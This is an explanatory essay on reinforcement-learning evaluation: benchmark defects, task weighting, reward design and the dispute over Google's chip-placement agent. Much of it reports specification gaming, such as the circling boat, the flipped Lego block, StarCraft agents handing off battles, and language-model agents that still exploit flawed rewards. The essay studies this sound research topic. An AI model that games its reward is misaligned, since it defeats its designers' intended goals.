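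It is unclear how much the defects changed the benchmark's conclusions. Moumni and colleagues carried out 56 new runs to compare shared and separate random numbers. The station failures differed in every matched pair, but the team found no significant change in an earlier comparison of two reward designs. They also found no significant effect of the missing inputs on outcomes such as waiting time.

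These null results are almost uninformative. Each test used seven pairs of runs, so the smallest p-value it could produce was 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. After correction for eight comparisons, the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.006 for any result to be significant. Moumni and colleagues warn that seven seeds gave them little power, but in these tests no effect, however large, could have been significant.

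Their remedy is an eight-item checklist, and a program can check most of the items. For example, two agents with the same seed should face identical events in the environment, and one rejected car should raise the counter by exactly one. They later applied the checklist to a new version of the benchmark and found two more defects. One kept cars at the chargers after they had finished charging, so stations appeared full in 585 consecutive episodes. The checklist missed three other defects, which the team found by general inspection. All ten defects come from a single project, so they show that such errors can survive in a working benchmark but not how common such errors are.

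### Which tasks count, and how much?

The choice of tasks can determine which algorithm has the best average, as in the example of the maze and the pole. Castro found this with real games, where the ranking of DQN and Rainbow could change dramatically from one subset of the Atari games to another.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They studied offline learning, in which a program learns from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error, and trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets. No algorithm was best on every dataset, and groups of datasets about as large as established benchmarks could give sharply different rankings. The team tuned the algorithms extensively on each dataset, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences.

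An equal-weight average also counts similar tasks as separate evidence. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging to correct this in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Jordan and colleagues later drew on it for their adversarial weighting, in which one player picks algorithms and another picks task weights.

In the earlier example of this game, the maze had 44% of the weight and the pole-balancing task 56%. If someone added an exact copy of the pole task, Nash averaging would give the two pole tasks 28% each, and the algorithms' overall scores would stay the same. With an ordinary average, the copy would raise the pole task's share from half to two-thirds.

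Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores on 54 Atari games for 20 agents, including DQN, Rainbow and the human reference player. With Nash weights, the human tied for first place. They concluded that programs had appeared better than humans because the benchmark contained many games that suited programs and few that tested specifically human skills.

The tie shows only that no program beat the human on average on some mix of games, not that the human was as good as the best programs on most games. Such ties are common because every agent that the first player uses at equilibrium must have the same score. The programs also date from 2018 or earlier, and any program that beats the human on every game will be ahead whatever the weights. The "human" is a single reference score for each game, so neither kind of average can establish how programs compare with people in general.

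*Deviation Ratings* (2025), a later analysis with a related method, found a similar pattern. The human ranked third from last when all games had equal weight, but did relatively well on games that were difficult for the programs.

Nash averaging also has drawbacks. The weights depend on which agents are in the comparison, and a small change in the scores can shift them abruptly. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports that the method did poorly at recovering the overall ranking of eight Atari agents from a limited number of results. On 15 of the 57 games, the agents' order was very different from the overall one, so putting more weight on those games could easily give a misleading ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues say that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. Someone who needs a program for a particular job should give most weight to the tasks that resemble that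 job. Nash weights are more useful for checking whether a claimed lead depends on the mix of tasks.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Without shared tasks, each team would test its method on its own problem, and readers couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better algorithm or an easier problem. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement-learning environments, compares standard tasks to the control variables in an experiment. The problems with Hopper and Atari are reasons to specify shared tasks more exactly, because two teams using different settings are not really testing on the same task.

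Castro defends Atari in particular, although many researchers consider it "saturated" because further gains are hard. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so reinforcement-learning researchers could not shape them to suit their algorithms. The games are varied, and most reviewers understand them. Researchers have also extended the benchmark without replacing it, for example with sticky actions, a continuous joystick and a miniature version that needs far less computing time.

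Algorithms can still overfit to the games despite their origin, because researchers have developed algorithms on them for more than a decade. *Building2Building* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for controlling buildings, says it is still unclear whether progress on games and robots extends to other fields. Castro lists ten practical uses of reinforcement learning, from matching drivers with passengers at Lyft to steering balloons in the stratosphere, but adds that most, if not all, needed a team of experts. So the methods can be useful outside benchmarks, but a high benchmark score doesn't mean that a new user can apply them without expert help.

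Castro agrees with Jordan and colleagues that researchers should spend less effort ranking algorithms and more finding out how they work, and considers Atari well suited to the second task. A researcher might ask which games a new method improves, what those games have in common, and whether the improvement survives a change of settings. Answering these questions requires a weaker assumption than ranking algorithms does. If a method helps because it handles rare rewards better, the finding can apply to any problem with rare rewards, even one that is otherwise unlike a video game.

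Atari is not ideal for finding out why an algorithm fails, because researchers can't easily change one property of a game and leave the rest alone. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts that Atari and MuJoCo are effective for comparing algorithms but argues that they make it difficult to diagnose their failures. It proposes artificial tasks whose properties researchers can adjust separately. These tasks are better for isolating a cause, but their designers decide which difficulties to include, so researchers would still need tasks like Atari to check that the cause matters outside the artificial ones.

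## Does a high reward mean the system does what its designers wanted?

A benchmark score can be a poor guide to other tasks, and it can also mislead about the task the system trained on. Designers write a proxy reward to stand in for the intended objective, which is what they want the system to do. They use a proxy because the intended objective may be hard to measure, or because an untrained system would achieve it too rarely to learn from it. When a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

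### Standing still for 1,000 points

Suppose a two-legged robot receives, at each step, one point for staying up plus its speed in metres per second. This is Hopper's reward without the torque penalty. Episodes are as long as Hopper's, and the designers want the robot to walk as far as it can.

| Behaviour | Steps before the end | Return | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 m |
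| Walks at speed 3, then falls | 200 | 800 | 4.8 m |
| Walks at speed 3 throughout | 1,000 | 4,000 | 24 m |

A robot that switches from clumsy walking to standing still raises its return by 200 points but no longer does what its designers wanted. The best policy in the table still walks, so the reward ranks good walking above standing still, but ranks standing still above early attempts at walking. At speed 3, walking scores higher than standing only if the robot stays up for more than 250 steps. A program that improves its policy in small steps may settle on standing and never learn to walk that long.

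### Random search on the Humanoid

This happened when Mania, Guy and Recht looked for the simplest method that could solve the standard MuJoCo robot tasks (*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each action is a weighted sum of the robot's observations, so a policy is a table of weights, M, rather than a neural network. For Hopper, with eleven observations and three torques, the table has 33 numbers.

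The method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), starts with every weight at zero. It draws a random table of changes, δ, and runs one episode with a small multiple of δ added to the weights and another with it subtracted. If adding gives a return of 1,100 and subtracting gives 900, the weights should move towards δ. ARS tries N such directions, keeps the b directions that produced the highest returns, and makes the update

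$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\Big((r_1^{+} - r_1^{-})\,\delta_1 + \cdots + (r_b^{+} - r_b^{-})\,\delta_b\Big)$$

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the returns from adding and subtracting the perturbation, α sets the step size, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns in the update. Dividing by σ_R keeps the steps from growing as the returns become more variable. The strongest versions also rescale each observation using the average and spread of the observations so far. ARS could not train the Humanoid without this rescaling.

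The best ARS policy for the Humanoid averaged 11,600 points, the highest score Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. Another research team had called this robot one of the hardest control problems that reinforcement learning could solve. ARS typically reached 6,000 points in 21 minutes on a 48-processor machine, and it used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. SAC did better on HalfCheetah, where it reached about 11,500 points after ten million steps and ARS reached 5,024.

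The highest scores came from the best of many settings on three seeds. Because ARS is fast, the team could also train it with 100 seeds on each robot. It succeeded in about 70% of runs on most robots, but only 20% on Walker2d. Some of the unsuccessful runs needed more training, and others had converged on a poor way of moving. The conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, describes Humanoids that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.

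Four of the six robots, including Hopper and the Humanoid, receive a survival bonus at every step until they fall. The Humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so standing still for 1,000 steps scores 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Toppling forward at the very end scores slightly more. Earlier papers had counted the task as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points. A motionless Humanoid passes the first threshold about halfway through an episode and almost reaches the second by the end. Mania and colleagues considered neither threshold meaningful for locomotion and used 6,000.

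The bonus also led ARS to find policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps, so the team removed it during training and restored it for the final scores. They suggest that the benchmark's designers had added it to help policies that choose actions partly at random, which can't stand still as easily. Removing it is a form of reward design, so some of ARS's success on these robots may come from a better training reward rather than the search method.

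At least 6,600 of the 11,600 points in ARS's Humanoid record came from moving, since the bonus can contribute at most 5,000. But a high score on these tasks is weak evidence for a sophisticated method, because a table of weights can earn one. Mania and colleagues called it an "uncomfortable conclusion" that the field's evaluations could not establish whether new methods solve the problems they address. They also warned that such simple policies might fail on harder tasks, where neural networks could be worth using.

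Nobody knows the highest possible score on the MuJoCo tasks, so even a record score may be far from good walking. Mania and colleagues proposed adding a classical problem as a benchmark, the linear quadratic regulator, in which a controller has to keep a simple system steady with little control effort. Engineers who know how the system behaves can compute the best controller and measure how far a learned one falls short. Mania and colleagues found that ARS came close to the best controller on their test case, but a method that first estimated the system's behaviour needed orders of magnitude less data. Comparing ARS only with other learning methods would not have revealed this difference in data use, because most of them don't estimate the system's behaviour.

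### Boats, blocks and StarCraft

The standing Humanoid was stuck below the highest return, but a system can also score well without doing what its designers wanted. In the racing game CoastRunners, people understand the goal as finishing the race, preferably first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a boat that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

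OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing because its researchers assumed that the score reflected finishing the race. A results table would have made the program look 20% better than people at racing, and running it with more seeds would only have made that figure more precise.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected about 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and was easier than picking the block up and placing it.

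A newer collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, contains 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. Several show how a sensible-looking proxy fails:

- **NetHack.** The goal of this dungeon game is to bring an amulet back to the surface, which programs achieve too rarely to learn from. Researchers therefore often train them on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters.
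- **StarCraft II.** The reward counted damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields recover over time, so the program let them recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off.
- **Grasping.** People watched video clips of a robot hand and judged which clip looked closer to success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold it.
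- **Pokémon.** A program earned rewards for seeing new screens, which its designer hoped would make it explore. It stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing new images.

The reward is not always at fault. In another StarCraft experiment, which gave no extra points for damage, the returns rose and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the games, they saw that the program had learned to run its units out of the area where it controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over and fought the battle competently. The researchers wanted the program they were training to win on its own.

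The humanoid's episodes normally end when its torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. One team removed that limit while searching for as many different gaits as possible. They had assumed that a robot could not move with its feet off the ground the whole time, but the humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. The torso limit had also served as an unstated rule about what counts as walking.

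Both collections consist of cases that somebody found surprising enough to report. They show that the problem takes many forms, but they can't show how often it happens, because nobody counted the rewards that worked as intended.

### Do more capable agents do worse?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, defined a "true" reward for each of four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and made nine flawed proxies for these rewards. They trained agents on the proxies and measured the true reward. They mainly studied what happened as the agents became more capable, which they tested chiefly by making the networks larger.

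For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One case concerns cars joining a highway. The true reward included average journey time, and the proxy used average speed instead. Suppose ten cars each have three kilometres to go (the numbers are invented). If the tenth car merges, all ten slow to 25 metres per second and take two minutes. If it waits on the ramp, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all ten to 27 and so raises the proxy. But if it waits for an hour, the average journey takes more than seven and a half minutes.

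In the simulation, small networks learned to merge and large ones learned to stop the car. The small networks did better on the true reward only because they had not found the policy that scored best on the proxy. A team that tested the reward with a small network would have seen no problem.

Checking that proxy and true reward usually rise together is not enough protection. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes of each policy and found that it was positive in most cases, even where the true reward had fallen. The correlation only describes episodes from the current policy, and further training can produce a policy with quite different episodes, in which the two rewards no longer agree.

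Like larger networks, longer training and finer control can lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. With this proxy, a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after a period in which both rewards rose. In the traffic task, finer control of the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

Some of these results count as failures only if one accepts the researchers' "true" reward. In the insulin task, the proxy reward was based on the patient's medical risk, and the true reward on the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin (at $0.32 a unit) cost more than the emergency visits it prevented (at $1,350 each). A patient who can't afford insulin might call that a failure, but a doctor might not. In the pandemic task, larger networks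 imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward also included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak. The three traffic cases are more convincing, since few people would want a car to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy by comparing its actions with a trusted policy's. Their detectors scored between 45% and 89%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

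### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe however the training goes. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′, among those the system could adopt, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

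A proxy J₁ is hackable with respect to the intended objective J₂ if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂. The two-legged robot's reward is hackable, with early walking as π and standing still as π′. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising J₁ never lowers J₂.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the one unrewarded room is worth no more to the owner than either rewarded room.

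That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages half a point under both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing under the proxy and one point under the owner's reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy even though the second is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved in general that if a system can adopt any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so small changes in those frequencies can raise one return while lowering the other unless the two rewards' weights point in the same direction. Considering only policies that are nearly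 optimal for the proxy does not help. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a proxy is safe, but it gives little indication of how likely hacking is in practice. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Experiments by Pan and colleagues support this caution, since four of their nine imperfect proxies caused no fall in the true reward as networks grew. Designers can't prove a proxy safe just by making it resemble what they want, so they have to test what the trained system does.

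### How designers write rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and developed eight checks for common flaws. One check, which needs no training run, compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

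For the remaining two, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash the reward would accept. Suppose a successful ten-kilometre trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −100 (invented numbers). Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return if half of all trips end in a crash:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-100) = 0$$

That is one crash every 15 kilometres, since each crash comes with one complete trip and one half trip. The penalty for a crash would have to be about ten million points to make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres.

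Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still count as acceptable. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

A huge penalty could teach a beginner never to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept this difficulty but say that designers can solve it without changing the goal, by starting with a small penalty and increasing it to its proper value as the car improves. Cars trained with a reward that is too lenient did not necessarily crash often. The team saw no catastrophic loopholes in the papers, perhaps because designers had already adjusted their rewards whenever a car behaved badly.

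At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Designers add these rewards and penalties because the real goal, a safe arrival, comes too late to guide learning. But they can change which policy earns the most reward, as the targets did in the boat race.

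Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a system, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed also used trial and error, and they tested its effects.

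The task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer sets the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team tried thousands of such rewards with different algorithms, learning rates and discount factors, and always measured how long the agent went without hunger. Rewards that worked well in one set-up could do badly in another, and the rankings of the rewards were largely uncorrelated across set-ups.

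Researchers can overfit a reward to an algorithm, just as they can overfit settings to a seed. This makes some comparisons unfair. If a team adjusts a reward until its own method learns well and then trains a baseline on the same reward, the baseline may do worse only because nobody shaped the reward for it. The usual remedies, such as equal tuning budgets and new seeds, don't remove this advantage.

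Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted, although the world had only 16 squares.

The experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty (again, invented numbers). This ranks the situations sensibly, but an agent can earn close to 0.9 per step by standing at the water and drinking forever without eating. An agent that eats has to keep walking back to the water while thirsty, and by a rough calculation it averages about 0.7, so the agent that never eats earns more.

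Booth and colleagues could count these mistakes because the task had a known goal. In most real projects, the reward that designers adjust is also their only precise statement of the goal.

### Bugs, welcome surprises and vague intentions

Some of the famous cases look like ordinary software faults. The designer of the Pokémon program fixed the flower problem by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen. The StarCraft team changed the boundary so the built-in player could no longer take over. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid task, some agents exploited a fault that froze the plane at the start of a level while the clock kept running.

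Fixing one fault may expose another. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders first ran away forever across an endless plain. After the researchers added boundaries, the hiders learned to push ramps through the walls and out of reach, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption about the environment rather than the bug itself. Designers of a real traffic system could make the same mistake by assuming that its software has no security holes.

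An unexpected solution can also be better than the one the designers had in mind. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that experts first took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. People don't generally call it reward hacking, because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate welcome solutions from unwelcome ones.

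They add that the same behaviour can be good for one purpose and bad for another. If researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can find a high return, the boat in the lagoon is a success. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't justify reading the benchmark as a test of racing. Similarly, Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because the terms imply that the agent is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward.

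Designers often don't know exactly what they want until they see something they dislike. For example, it is unclear whether a Humanoid that walks backwards has failed, because the reward depends on speed in one direction and not on which way the robot faces. The team that removed the fall limit was looking for unusual gaits, so for them the sliding humanoid was a discovery, but an engineer who needed a robot to climb stairs would have rejected it.

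Designers can legitimately learn from such surprises. Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward when a system's behaviour has improved the designer's understanding of the task, but not changes made only to help an algorithm learn. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason led to a change. If a team decides what it intended after seeing the results, it can call any high score a success.

This doubt applies less to the boat race and the parked cars, because almost anyone would have agreed beforehand that a racing boat should finish the race and that a car should stay parked rather than crash. The evidence is weaker where the behaviour counts as a failure only under the researchers' own choice of "true" reward, as with the insulin doses.

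### Learning the reward instead

People can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can describe it, so a natural remedy is to learn the reward from their judgments. A network called the reward model learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

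The robot hand that hovered in front of the camera came from this kind of training. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, but a learned reward can fail even if people judge every clip correctly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because training changes the policy's behaviour, so the policy reaches situations that were rare in the data, where the model's errors matter more. A sufficiently low error does guarantee a good policy, so better data and models help. But a reward model's accuracy on held-out examples alone does not measure how well the resulting system will behave.

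Skalse and colleagues concluded in 2022 that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy separately before anyone relies on it. They also observed that developers who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

That observation predates most of today's language-model agents, which developers also train with reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues report that these agents still exploit flawed rewards and environments, and that their broader abilities can make the problem worse.

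## What did the dispute over Google's chip-placement system show?

In June 2021, researchers at Google reported that a reinforcement-learning system could lay out parts of a computer chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the system, later named AlphaChip, to design its own processors. Other researchers dispute whether anyone outside Google can reproduce the result, and whether the system's proxy reward is closely related to the quality of the finished chip.

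### Placing macros on a chip

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block may contain hundreds of macros (large components such as memories) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). The positions of the macros affect the length of the wires and the room left for everything else.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used PPO to train an agent that puts macros on a grid one at a time, largest first. A simpler program then places the standard cells in clusters. The reward is zero until the layout is complete, and then

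$$R = -\,\text{wire length} - \lambda \times \text{congestion} - \gamma \times \text{density}$$

The wire length is a quick estimate, found by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the components a wire has to connect. For components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is about 7. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring would be in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components fill the space. Researchers call the same sum with the signs reversed the proxy cost, so a lower cost is better.

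Chip designers care about power, area and timing. If signals arrive too late, the chip can't run at its intended speed, so designers check the lateness of the worst signal and the total lateness. Commercial software can calculate these figures, but one evaluation takes up to 72 hours, and training the agent requires tens of thousands of examples. Mirhoseini and colleagues called the software's output the "true reward" but trained the agent on a proxy.

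Google's researchers trained the agent for 48 hours on 20 blocks from the TPU, Google's AI processor, and then for up to six hours on each of five new blocks. The headline figure of six hours leaves out the initial 48. They described the layouts as at least comparable to human ones "in all key metrics". In their results, the maximum lateness of any signal was lower than in the human layout on all five blocks, but total lateness was higher on three of them, at 170 nanoseconds against 98 in one case. The agent also did better than RePlAce, an academic program whose layouts for three blocks broke limits on timing or congestion. The comparison has only one layout per method for each block, so it doesn't show how much the results vary.

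### The first attempts to reproduce it

A second team at Google compared the agent with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that moves and swaps macros at random, accepting some harmful changes early on but fewer as it continues. Markov (2024) reports in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that simulated annealing usually reached better proxy costs in less time. The team had access to TPU blocks, which no outsider has had.

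Google did not allow the team to publish. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply that an internal committee found that the team's experiments did not support its conclusions. They say they also gave the committee scripts with which the agent beat the team's simulated annealing. Nobody outside Google can check either account.

Google published code for the agent in January 2022, but supplied two functions, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read. A team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt both functions and tested the agent on public chip designs. In their paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), simulated annealing and a commercial program from Cadence generally did better than Google's code. IEEE Spectrum's *Ending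 an Ugly Chapter in Chip Design* described Google's system as competitive, though usually not the best, even when it had not been trained on other chips first.

People on both sides had a stake in the outcome. Kahng helped create RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose in his critique that he had co-authored the second Google team's unpublished paper. Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded the chip-design company Ricursive, which investors valued at $4 billion in January 2026, according to SVDaily's *Ricursive Intelligence Scores $400 Million Series A* (2026).

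### Google's objections and a second test

Goldie and colleagues argued that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, the stage in which the system trains on other blocks, and so had not tested their method. They compared this to judging a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the team had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen old chip technology.

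The San Diego team answered with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. By then, Google had released a pre-trained model. The table compares the set-ups.

| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
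| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team also doubled the length of training. It still used half the hardware Google had originally used, but cited a later paper by Google researchers suggesting that running more collecting programs mainly saves time. On the one design that Google had published, the team's proxy costs were 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's own files. This is good evidence that the team was running the code properly.

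The updated test covered three designs, each in three technologies. Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained agent in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven. Cheng and colleagues counted six cases in which the agent had less total lateness. On one large design, the agent used about 21,500 processor-hours, while simulated annealing used about 900.

Pre-training mattered, as Google had said. On an enlarged design with 532 macros, the agent failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's model. Simulated annealing still had a slightly lower proxy cost, 0.693 against the agent's 0.707, and took 10 hours instead of 189. Google has not released the pre-training data, and Markov worries that it may include test designs. Any such overlap would probably have helped the agent, so it can't explain why simulated annealing did better.

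The two sides now roughly agree that the starting layout matters little. Google's code had used a starting layout from commercial software to group the standard cells, a step the 2021 paper did not mention. In 2023 the San Diego team found that a good starting layout shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed the step on one TPU block and found that the results were no worse. When the San Diego team repeated its test with the newer code, the starting layout made little difference to the final chip metrics. Each of these tests used a single design, but the agreement makes it unlikely that the agent's results depended on the unreported step.

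### Does a lower proxy cost mean a better chip?

Simulated annealing and the agent both minimise the proxy cost, so comparing them on that measure shows only which is the better optimiser. The San Diego team also ran commercial software on the finished layouts. The results below are for the 45 nm version of BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
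|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
| Google's agent, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Cadence's program | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human expert had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. The parts of the proxy cost explain much of this. In these tests, congestion and density each had a weight of 0.5, so the pre-trained agent's cost was

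$$0.066 + 0.5 \times 1.053 + 0.5 \times 0.755 = 0.970$$

and the human's was

$$0.054 + 0.5 \times 1.260 + 0.5 \times 1.158 = 1.263$$

The human layout had shorter wires but scored much worse on congestion and density. Yet the software could wire both layouts without breaking manufacturing rules, so the penalty did not correspond to a fault in the finished layout. The mismatch also appeared in the 7 nm version, so old technology doesn't explain it. There, the human layout again had a higher proxy cost than the pre-trained agent's, 1.186 against 0.908, but a quarter of the total lateness.

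BlackParrot is only one design, so for a broader check, Cheng and colleagues took 30 of the agent's layouts for Ariane, a smaller processor, and measured how well the proxy cost predicted their ranking on each final metric. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total lateness. If two of these layouts are picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost will have shorter wires about 70% of the time, but less total lateness only about 55% of the time. Because the sample is only 30 layouts, the true correlation for total lateness could be as high as about 0.3.

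Goldie and colleagues defend the proxy by arguing that machine-learning systems often train on signals only weakly correlated with the real goal, as language models do when they learn to predict the next word. They also note that a separate project, AutoDMP, found that similar costs correlated with final metrics. They object that the 2023 version of the correlation test excluded layouts with a cost above 0.9, which included most of their own results.

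The updated test also leaves out poor layouts, using a cut-off of 1.0. This tends to lower a correlation, so the proxy may still help steer an agent away from bad layouts early in training. But comparing good methods depends on differences among good layouts, where the proxy cost is a poor predictor of timing.

Timing also varies widely between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained the agent from scratch nine times on Ariane, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average for proxy cost but 55% for total lateness, which ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three runs with the same seed gave 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. If timing on TPU blocks varies even roughly as much, the single layouts in the 2021 paper can't show whether the agent or the engineers had better total timing.

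### The evidence inside Google

Google's best evidence on final quality is a blind study that Goldie and colleagues describe. In May 2020, engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. The agent beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The study avoids the proxy problem because it used final metrics. However, Google says software licences prohibit it from publishing comparisons with named products, and it has not released the blocks, so outsiders can't repeat the study.

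In the San Diego tests, by contrast, Cadence's program usually produced shorter wires than the agent. Goldie and colleagues called it unfair to compare their method with closed software released years later. Cheng and colleagues responded by testing versions of the program from 2019 onwards on one design and got similar results. Google's findings and the San Diego findings could both be true if the agent works better on TPU blocks than on the public designs, or if Google's study used different commercial programs.

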